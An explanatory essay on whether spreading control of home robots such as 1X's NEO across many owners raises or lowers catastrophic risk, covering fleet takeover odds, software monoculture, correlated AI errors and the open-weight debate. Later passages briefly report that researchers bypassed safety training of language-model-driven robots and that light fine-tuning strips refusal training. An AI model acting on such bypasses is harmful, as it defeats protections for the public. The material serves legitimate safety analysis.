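# Does spreading control of embodied AI across millions of owners help or hurt safety?

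## Who owns a home robot and who can command it

Embodied AI is an AI system that acts on the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. If capable machines of this kind become common, millions of households might each control their own, or a few companies and governments might control very large numbers of them. The safety question is which pattern makes a catastrophe less likely, meaning something like mass deaths or the overthrow of a government. Minor injuries and breakages are excluded because household machines will cause them under any arrangement.

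Millions of people already own simple forms of embodied AI. Robot vacuums map a home and steer around the furniture, robot mowers do similar work on lawns, and many consumer drones can hold their position in wind and fly home when the battery runs low. Millions of cars can steer and brake while a driver watches. Cars that drive with nobody at the wheel are mostly taxis owned by the companies that run them. A car weighs well over a tonne and can do far more damage than a vacuum, but each of these machines does a narrow job. Very few households yet own a general-purpose robot with hands that can open a door, pick up a knife or turn on a stove.

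### How many humanoids there are, and where

Most companies that want to sell a general-purpose home robot propose a humanoid, with two arms and usually two legs. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third-quarter figure roughly matches the number of installations Counterpoint reported for all of 2025 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

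Other counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 agree on the order of magnitude but differ a good deal within it. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports nearly 25,000 from IDC, another research firm.

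Hardly any humanoid robots go to homes. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) lists the uses that account for over 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and housework is not among them. The remainder could include several hundred household robots at most, unless Counterpoint counted some private buyers under another use. According to IDC (2026), more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues. With so few capable robots in homes, most evidence about how they might go wrong has to come from older connected products.

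The numbers could rise quickly. IDC expects global shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to build a million Optimus humanoids a year. But Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that outside customers will have to wait until around the end of 2027, and that industrial jobs come first.

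### Four powers over a robot

Buying a robot determines who legally owns it, but not who controls it, meaning who can in practice command it, update it, stop it or observe through it.

Commanding a robot means giving it a task or steering its limbs directly, for instance from a virtual-reality headset. Updating it means replacing its software, including the AI model that turns a request into movement. The maker (the company that builds the robot and usually runs its servers) normally does this with an over-the-air update, which sends new software through a network. Stopping a robot can mean pressing a switch on its body, sending a halt order from a server or disabling the owner's account. Observing it means using its cameras and microphones or reading the records of what it has done.

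Several parties can hold the same power over a home robot at once. Each additional person who can command the robot increases the risk of misuse, but letting more people stop it is mostly a safeguard. The exception is that someone could misuse a remote stop to shut down a robot that a disabled owner relies on to get out of bed.

The power to update a robot's software matters most, because whoever has it can usually obtain the other three. New software can change whose commands the robot accepts, where its camera images go and whether the stop button in the app still works. The main exception is a switch that physically cuts the current to the motors, which works whatever the software does, provided somebody can reach it.

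### One instruction, from the phone to the motors

NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X, is a good example of a home robot whose owner and controller can be different. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced that customers could buy it for $20,000, or subscribe for $499 a month and wait longer. The robot weighs 66 pounds and can carry 55.

Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit buys a place on a waitlist to purchase the robot or subscribe to it. The robot is for personal, domestic use only, and the customer may not resell it or pass it on, which few people would expect of a $20,000 purchase. The terms do not cover updates or remote stopping. Customers get a separate document, the Terms of Sale, when they pay. Subscribers get a right to use the robot, so 1X presumably still owns it. 1X has announced the same machine for buyers and subscribers, so this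 legal difference would hardly be noticeable at home.

No ordinary household appears to have had a NEO by early November 2026. 1X took 10,000 preorders in five days, but its *NEO Factory* (2026), posted in April, said that employees testing the robot at home had priority and promised that customer deliveries would start within the year. In November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as upcoming. This section therefore describes the product as 1X has advertised it, filling gaps where necessary with how connected household devices usually work.

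An owner at the office who wants the kitchen table cleared before dinner can schedule the chore in a phone app and monitor the robot there. With a headset as well, the owner can pilot the robot from anywhere in the world, according to 1X's *NEO* product page. Someone who picks up the unlocked phone or steals the account password might do the same. At home, the owner can speak to the robot, and perhaps a guest can too.

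A request that the owner sends from the office has to cross the internet. In connected household products, it normally goes to a server that the maker runs or rents, which checks the account and forwards the message. Piloting a robot from anywhere practically requires such a relay. The maker's staff, if they have the right access, could block a request, alter it or send one that the owner never made. An intruder with the same access could do the same to every robot that the server handles.

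The AI model then has to work out what clearing a table involves. 1X's model, Redwood AI, uses both camera images and language. A chip inside the robot does much of the computing, including perception, reasoning and the functions most critical to safety, so a lost connection need not disable the robot in the middle of a task. But the owner still has little say over the model. 1X trains it, and said in its launch announcement that every software update would bring new abilities. The same instruction may therefore produce different behaviour in April than it did in March, even if the owner has changed nothing.

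For chores the model can't do, the owner can book what 1X calls an Expert, an employee who guides the robot remotely while it learns the task. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, this happens only on request. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners set the hours when an operator may take over and can mark rooms such as bedrooms as no-go zones. The Robot Report adds that the robot can blur the faces of people it deals with. These limits are sensible, but they appear to be settings in software that 1X writes and updates, so they restrain the individual operator far more than the company or anyone who breaks into its systems.

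The motors come last, pulling on tendons to move the limbs. 1X designed them for gentle, low-energy movement and wrapped the body in soft material. These features should make a collision less dangerous no matter who is giving the orders, but they do little to prevent other harms, such as the robot turning on a gas tap. A person in the room can physically intervene. Waiting for the battery to run down is less promising, because it lasts about four hours and NEO can plug itself in.

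The robot also sends out information from its two cameras and four microphones, and 1X wants some of it for training. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told an interviewer. Owners can opt out, according to a company answer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The rules for the rest of the information are less clear. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) deals mainly with visitors to the website and does not mention the robot's cameras, though it allows 1X to give personal information to law enforcement in response to lawful requests. TechRadar also relayed one Reddit user's fear that police with a warrant might have an operator search a home while its owner was out shopping. This is speculation, but it describes one way the state could gain a power that the maker holds, without any change in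 who owns the robot.

Other makers also keep a connection to their machines, as 1X does. AGIBOT and Unitree, two Chinese makers, together ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoids. AGIBOT's *AimMaster Privacy Policy* (2026) covers apps and websites for remote operation and deployment, and Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need a remote operator while the robots are in training. Tens of thousands of humanoids may therefore have thousands of legal owners but only a handful of companies that can connect to them remotely.

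### Four arrangements

The word fleet usually suggests common ownership, as with taxis. For safety it is more useful to count as one fleet all the robots that take commands or updates from the same source, whoever owns them. A million NEOs in a million homes would be a single fleet in this sense. Four arrangements then cover most of the possibilities:

| Arrangement | Who commands | Who updates | Who can stop it | Who observes |
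|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline robot under its owner | Household | Household, or nobody | Household | Household |
| Owned robot on its maker's servers | Household and maker | Maker | Household on the spot, maker remotely | Household and maker |
| Company fleet | Company | Company or its supplier | Company, sometimes a bystander | Company |
| State fleet | Government agency | Agency or its contractor | Agency, sometimes a bystander | Agency |

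An offline robot would run its AI model on its own chip or on a computer in the house. The model might be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. NEO's hardware suggests that enough computing power now fits inside a robot, but few makers have shown interest in selling a machine they can neither improve nor learn from. Such a robot would also get no software fixes unless its owner fetched them.

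1X is selling robots that households own but that run on the maker's servers, and this is the most likely arrangement for homes over the next few years. It can resemble either of its neighbours in the table, depending on which power one examines. The household decides what the robot does on most days, but the maker decides what it is able to do and can probably overrule the household.

In a company fleet, the owner and the controller are largely the same. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". That fleet would equal roughly a quarter to a half of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026. Renting separates the two roles a little. Counterpoint Research expects dedicated platforms to emerge for managing and maintaining leased humanoids, so a theme park may direct the robots on its premises while someone else maintains the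 software.

In a state fleet, an army, a police force or some other public body holds the same powers. Governments already fly drones this way. A government with enough legal authority or leverage over a maker can also gain some control of machines it never bought, so the line between a state fleet and the other arrangements is not sharp.

### Two opposing answers

One view is that spreading control makes a catastrophe less likely, because a catastrophe would probably require many robots to act harmfully together, and independent ownership makes that hard to arrange. A malicious owner commands only one or a few machines. A fault in one household's software stays in that household if the neighbours run different software. A would-be dictator who wanted to replace soldiers with robots would have to persuade many households or hack their machines one by one, whereas he could take control of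 a central fleet with a single order. People who take this view worry most about the central server, the company that runs it and the government that can pressure the company, because a stolen password or a bad update could compromise every robot on the same day.

The opposing view is that spreading control makes a catastrophe more likely. Among a million owners, some will want to hurt people, and far more will never change a default password or install a security update. A company with professional security staff can watch its robots for signs of trouble, fix all of them overnight, trace a misused machine to an account and shut it down remotely. Households can do little of this, and almost none of it for each other if their robots are offline. An attacker who finds one flaw in a popular model may also be able to take over thousands of neglected machines, even if they have different owners.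 People who hold this view prefer a few controllers, whom a regulator can license, inspect and sue.

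## How risk adds up across many owners

People on the two sides often have different catastrophes in mind. Overthrowing a government might take hundreds of thousands of robots, while releasing a deadly pathogen might take only one. The catastrophe threshold is the number of robots that must act harmfully together to cause a catastrophe. Whether spreading control helps depends mainly on this threshold and on whether robots with different owners or makers go wrong independently.

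Nobody has measured the relevant probabilities for household robots, so every figure in the robot examples that follow, including the recurring 1%, is illustrative rather than estimated.

### One server, ten makers or a million separate robots

Suppose a million households each own a robot, and each robot has a 1% chance per year of turning harmful because of its owner, a thief or a fault. Suppose also that the robots are independent, so one turning harmful doesn't make any other more likely to. The expected number of harmful robots is then 1,000,000 × 0.01, or 10,000 a year. The actual number would stay close to this average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically varies from the average) of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. A year with 20,000 harmful robots would be 100 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible.

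Now suppose that all million robots take commands from one server, and that an attacker has a 1% chance a year of taking it over completely. The expected number of harmful robots is still 10,000, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year all million become harmful at once. Comparing only average losses would show no difference between the two arrangements.

Ten makers, each with 100,000 robots on its own server, are an intermediate case. If each server has an independent 1% chance of being taken over in a year, the expected number of harmful robots is again 10,000. The chance that no server is taken over that year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance that at least one is. The chance that five or more are taken over in the same year is about 2 in 100 million. Nearly all of that comes from the 252 ways to pick exactly five servers out of ten, each with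 a probability of 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵.

If a catastrophe requires 100,000 compromised robots, one maker's fleet is enough, and splitting the robots among ten makers raises the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 9.6%. If it requires 500,000, at least five makers must be compromised in the same year, and splitting lowers the chance from 1% to about 2 in 100 million. Splitting becomes safer as soon as a catastrophe requires more than one fleet, because the chance that two or more makers are compromised in the same year is only 0.4%.

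| Catastrophe threshold (all figures illustrative) | One shared server | Ten independent makers | A million independent robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot | 1% | 9.6% | Practically certain |
| 5,000 robots | 1% | 9.6% | Practically certain |
| 20,000 robots | 1% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| 100,000 robots | 1% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| 200,000 robots | 1% | 0.4% | Practically zero |
| 500,000 robots | 1% | 2 in 100 million | Practically zero |

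The last column overstates the risk at low thresholds because it counts every robot that goes wrong at any time in the year. If 5,000 strangers each misuse one robot on different days, the result is a crime wave, but the robots are not acting together.

Splitting the robots up might also change the 1% yearly chance of takeover. Ten small makers may each be able to afford less security than one large maker, although a server that commands a million robots is a more tempting target. At a threshold of 500,000 robots, splitting would help as long as each small maker's yearly chance of takeover stayed below 15%, fifteen times that of the large maker. At a threshold of 100,000, each small maker's chance would have to be about a tenth of the large maker's just to keep the overall risk the same.

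The number of households does not affect the results for the shared server or the ten makers, because all the robots on one server form a single fleet whoever owns them.

### When separate makers fail for the same reason

The figure of 2 in 100 million comes from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the makers fail independently. Ten robot companies might buy the same chip, use the same free code library to process video, or build on the same AI model. A flaw in any of these could expose all ten. When one fault or attack disables or compromises many machines at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. According to *Developing generic prior distributions for common cause failure alpha factors*, such failures have been recognized as significant contributors to risk in nuclear power since the early days of probabilistic risk assessment, and the US regulator helps maintain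 a database of them.

Even a small shared risk invalidates the calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that each maker still has a 1% chance of takeover, but that 0.1 percentage points of it come from a component that all ten use. The chance that five or more are taken over together is then about 0.1%, some 40,000 times higher than before. At a threshold of 500,000, ten makers are still ten times safer than one server, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared component, and adding another ten makers that use it would barely reduce that risk. At a threshold of 100,000, sharing the component slightly lowers the risk. The chance that at least one maker is taken over drops from 9.6% to 8.7%, because more of the takeovers happen in the same year.

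No one could confirm a figure like 2 in 100 million by watching real makers, since it describes an event expected about once in 40 million years. Designers of critical systems sometimes run several separately written programs side by side and assume they will fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argued that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates such systems need. It is safer to treat the calculation for independent makers as a best case.

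### The software monoculture argument

Computer security researchers have argued over common-cause failure for more than twenty years, mostly about Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that almost all of the world's personal computers had the same flaws because they ran the same operating system. They called this a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

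Geer and colleagues thought that an attack on computers could threaten a whole society in two ways. An attacker might hit something unique and essential, such as air traffic control, which a society can defend by concentrating money and skilled people on it. Or an attack might cascade, with each infected machine infecting others. The Nimda and Slammer worms (malicious programs that spread between machines without human help) spread quickly this way because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Spare copies of a machine protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach every copy. A robot maker's server combines the two dangers, because it is a unique target and an attacker who takes it over can reach every robot without a worm.

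They proposed forbidding any operating system from running on more than half the machines in a critical industry or in government. A similar cap on robots would still let one maker control 500,000 of the million in the example, enough to reach the higher threshold alone. To prevent a catastrophe, a cap would have to keep each fleet well below the threshold. The present market for humanoids, which AGIBOT and Unitree dominate, is far more concentrated than such a cap would allow.

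The paper was controversial, and Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after it came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an early published exchange in which the two took opposing positions, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save money, although a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. This fairly describes how companies behave, but an airline can survive a grounding, so the comparison is little help in judging losses that a society could not recover from.

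Bruce Schneier, a security expert who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later described three flaws in its reasoning in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, so the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and experts who lock down one system may protect it better than ordinary administrators protect two. Third, running two systems is little safer than running one and gives an attacker more ways into the network.

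The first of these flaws matters less for robots that get updates from their maker's server. Windows computers differed because millions of people and companies set them up differently, but a maker can send identical software to every robot it has sold. Storm infected at most 1% of its possible victims, while someone who controlled the update server could target every robot connected to it.

The third flaw is the threshold problem in another form. Rich (2010) makes the general point in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* that diversity lowers the risk of a single catastrophic failure by adding more places where something can fail. In an office network, one weak machine may let an intruder reach everything else, so the threshold is close to one. Separate robot makers are better off as long as a break-in at one does not give access to the others.

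When the US Air Force decided to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, it asked Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, to convene experts on the security risks. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), separates attacks by what they exploit. Some exploit bad settings, and uniform software helps against these because specialists can prepare one safe configuration for everybody. Others exploit errors in the software itself, and uniform software makes these worse. Still others exploit the trust between machines, and diversity can make these worse because one compromised computer may let an attacker into the rest of its network.

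Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead, but to add artificial diversity. Software can randomly rearrange each copy of a program in memory without changing what the program does. An attack written for one copy then usually crashes another copy instead of taking it over. Microsoft had announced such a feature for Windows Vista in 2006. In a later article, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider defended combining a monoculture with automated diversity as a sensible policy.

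For home robots this would usually be a good trade, since a robot that freezes is much less dangerous than one that obeys an attacker. But the protection works only some of the time, and it doesn't stop an attacker who sends commands through the maker's own server, because a robot that accepts a genuine-looking order will carry it out however its memory is arranged.

### How much diversity helps in practice

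In a classic 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it. The students wrote 27 programs, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million test cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But the students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem, so their programs failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

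AI coding agents have now repeated the test. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used agents from five vendors to write 69 programs from the 1986 specification, in three programming languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with the original:

| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
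| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

Robot makers that use different coding agents or programming languages may therefore still ship some of the same mistakes. The agents' joint failures were rare in absolute terms, at about 420 per million inputs. But these inputs were random, and an attacker would search for ones that defeat several systems at once.

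Small differences between development teams probably do not help much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor changes in the conditions under which people write software would do little to prevent correlated failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) explained part of the reason in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. Any influence that two systems share, including the same inputs, tends to make them fail together. Robots from different makers will meet similar stairs, pets and badly worded requests. Littlewood and Strigini still thought diversity was worthwhile. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, the pair will almost never achieve the one-in-a-million failure rate that independence implies, but in experiments such combinations were much more reliable on average than a single program.

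The results for real security flaws are more encouraging than those for the student programs. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for 11 operating systems. It then narrowed the list to flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, excluding those in optional applications. Of the remaining flaws, 130 affected exactly two systems and 43 affected three. Only four affected four systems, two affected five and one affected six.

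The number of shared flaws depended heavily on common ancestry. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 shared 85 of these flaws, whereas Windows 2008 shared none with any of the three Linux systems in the study. The flaws found in the most systems were mostly in the code that handles basic internet traffic, which developers often reuse across systems. Those flaws could knock machines offline but not let an attacker take them over. If robots are similar, ten makers with separately developed software would get much of the benefit in the ten-maker calculation, but ten brands selling versions of the same software would get very little. The database records flaws rather than attacks, so it cannot show how often one intruder would have broken into several systems.

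AI models may be harder to diversify than operating systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If every robot maker buys or trains the best model it can, competition could therefore make their machines fail in more similar ways.

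The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions the researcher includes. But none of these choices can make copies of the same model independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters under the usual formula, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation.

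Answering questions is very different from controlling a robot, and nobody has published a comparable figure for robots from competing makers. But if ten makers license the same AI model, it would be unwise to treat them as ten independent makers when estimating the chance that the model's mistakes affect most robots at once.

### When one robot is enough

Dividing robots among makers offers no protection if a single robot can cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each of a million owners has a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe by misusing a robot. The chance that none of them does so is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of a catastrophe each year. With ten million owners, a catastrophe would be almost certain. But if the chance per owner were one in 100 million, a million owners would produce an annual risk of only about 1%. Like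 the earlier figures, these are illustrative, and nobody knows the actual chance per owner even roughly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop people from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

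In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person still could not devastate civilisation, because building and delivering hundreds of bombs would be very hard. But hundreds of people acting separately might each destroy a city, and the combined damage could devastate civilisation. The law of large numbers made 20,000 harmful robots practically impossible in the first calculation, but here it makes many harmful acts practically certain. If one owner in 10,000 commits some terrible act each year, a million owners will commit about 100, and the number will hardly ever fall below 70 by chance.

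How easy a destructive act is matters as much as how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. A household robot like 1X's NEO could create a risk on this scale only by helping its owner make or release something much deadlier than itself. How much it would add to what the owner could do without it is a separate question.

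Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy. The demand for data is reasonable, but a lack of past disasters would be weak evidence about a technology that people have only just acquired.

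The calculation also wrongly treats owners as independent. One widely reported attack could inspire others, as Bostrom recognises. If most robots ran the same AI model and it reliably refused to help with mass murder, their owners' chances of causing a catastrophe would all fall. If instructions for getting around the refusal spread, those chances could all rise again within days.

Another objection is that the remedy carries its own risks. Bostrom believes that a civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to deal with the worst inventions. Such a system would give enormous power to whoever ran it, and might radicalise some of the people it watched. Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities also includes cases in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction, for instance because whichever side strikes first would win a war. Moving robots from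 households to governments would not remove that danger.

Narrower controls may be enough for some threats. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people no longer buy their own synthesis machines. Similarly, a society could let millions of people own ordinary robots while centralising access to the few materials and tools that would let a robot kill on a huge scale.

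## Deliberate misuse by owners and the open-weight debate

People who want to hurt others can already do a great deal of damage without a robot. In 2016 one man in a lorry killed 86 people in Nice. A home robot like NEO would add little to the force its owner could apply with a car or a kitchen knife, but the owner could use it from another city, and it would not stop out of fear. Those advantages might tempt people who would otherwise be too frightened to act, so the number of assaults could rise.

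A technology's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built their analysis of AI misuse around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For one owner with one of today's home robots, the marginal risk of a catastrophe is probably tiny, but that may change as robots become cheaper and more skilful.

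For the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, sorted robot threats by attacker and severity:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare using people, AI and robots |
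| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign using people, AI and robots | Multiple mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extorting money | Lone or sporadic assaults | Mass-casualty event | — |

In this table, individuals can cause a mass-casualty event, but their cell for catastrophic damage contains only a dash. Vermeer and colleagues do not explain the dash. In the row above, the catastrophic outcome for an organised group is several mass-casualty events, so individuals seem to fall short only because they would cause one rather than several. Even several attacks on the scale of Nice would kill far fewer people than a pandemic, and the table has no entry for biological weapons.

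The table is an imperfect guide to misuse by owners because it assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and its attackers mostly hijack other people's robots. Hijackers don't have to buy the machines, and the police may struggle to identify them. An owner needs no hacking skills, but has to pay for every robot and may leave one at the scene.

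### What would let one owner do more

Buying more robots is the most obvious way for an individual to do what RAND expects only of a group. A hundred robots would cost $2 million at NEO's price, far more than most lone attackers could raise. If the price fell to a tenth of that, they would cost $200,000, which some attackers could borrow. The robots would still need space, electricity and repairs, and a maker might wonder why a private customer wanted so many.

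The need for accomplices may do more than cost to stop individuals from acting like groups. Anyone planning a large attack normally needs help from people who can get frightened, quarrel or go to the police. Robots do none of these things unless designed to. An AI model that could coordinate a hundred robots for one person would therefore remove a protection that societies now have without any effort.

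Greater dexterity would matter more than greater strength, because a robot that can handle ordinary tools can use most of what people have built for themselves. A stronger robot is more dangerous to the people in the room with it, but strength adds less to what its owner could do, since almost anyone can already hire a van or an excavator. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and they worry most about machines that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an advanced model.

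One proposal is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. Regulators might also limit speed, range of motion and torque (the turning force at a joint). For instance, a housekeeping robot could move slowly, and a robot that lifts elderly people could have a weak grip. These limits would prevent many injuries, but they would do little to stop an owner with patience from misusing a robot for delicate work, which needs neither speed nor strength.

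Of the delicate tasks a robot might do, skilled laboratory work matters most, because a biological weapon could let a single robot cause harm that would otherwise take a great many. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the evidence on language models and biological attacks. They cited two recent studies which found that the models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in obtaining the necessary information, and added that information might not be the main obstacle. This is reassuring about chatbots but much less so about robots, because if the main obstacle is practical skill, a robot as dexterous as a trained technician could remove it.

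Harm of this kind can also fall outside existing safety standards. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to research the safety of robots and other physical AI, object that these standards cover only harm on impact. The standards do not cover an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound, whether by accident or on someone's orders.

No robot sold to households can do a technician's job. A robot that could would still need equipment and materials, and suppliers can screen the customers who buy them. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits do not justify the extreme risk. Such a ban would be easier to enforce in a few hundred laboratories than in millions of homes, so it is most useful before household robots can do this work.

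The robot's own AI model might also refuse to help. But *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that researchers have bypassed the safety training of robots driven by language models in tests. And if owners can replace the model, its refusals protect the public only as long as owners can't get an equally capable model that doesn't refuse.

### The argument over open weights

AI researchers have argued for years about whether developers should publish the weights, or trained parameters, of their most capable models. Once a developer publishes them, every user can command and update the model, and the developer can no longer stop or observe it. This makes the open-weight debate the closest precedent for giving everyone control of a capable robot.

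Open models have several advantages, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine them more deeply than models they can reach only through a company's website. Users can run them on their own computers without sending private data to anyone. And no single company decides for everybody what the models may do. The same considerations favour a home robot that its household controls, especially since it carries cameras into bedrooms.

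They also expect open models to reduce monoculture, because users can customise them in different ways. This advantage is less certain, since customised copies of one model still share many of its flaws.

They propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst should name the threat and the likely attackers, describe how serious the threat already is without open models, and list the existing defences. The analyst should then present the evidence that open models add to the danger, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

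They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. The studies covered threats ranging from email scams to biological weapons. An incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

They assessed the marginal risk of two threats. They judged it low for automated searches for software security flaws, because attackers had used similar tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way. But they considered the risk from fake intimate images considerable. People with little skill could alter an open model to depict a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop, and the resulting images had already harmed victims.

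The paper found that, for most threats, the evidence was too weak to settle whether open models are safe, although people often cite the paper as evidence that they are.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that users can disable a released model's safeguards or train it further to give it dangerous abilities. The developer cannot undo the release or make anyone install a corrected version, and criminals have a good reason to keep the old one.

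They accepted that publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix mistakes. But a dangerous ability in an AI model takes longer to study than a mistake in a program and often has no simple fix, so attackers might gain more from openness. Still, they thought openness had brought large net benefits up to that point, and that only some highly capable future models would be too risky to release, at least at first. Developers could meanwhile release such models in stages or give vetted researchers special access.

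The two papers disagree partly because Kapoor and colleagues asked what evidence existed in 2024, while Seger and colleagues worried about models that nobody had yet built. They also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Waiting for evidence of harm is sensible if a developer can withdraw the product, but nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, even if evidence of harm appears. Acting on predictions instead would give up real benefits to prevent harms that might never happen. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

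The US government considered both arguments in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government monitor the models and prepare to act if the risks grew.

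### Removable safeguards and a short lead

Developers have since tried to build safeguards that still work when a hostile user controls the model. The best recent summary is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. The paper's pessimistic assessment of safeguards is more convincing because Z.AI has a commercial interest in openness.

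A small amount of further training often removes the effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. Users can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it for a harmless purpose.

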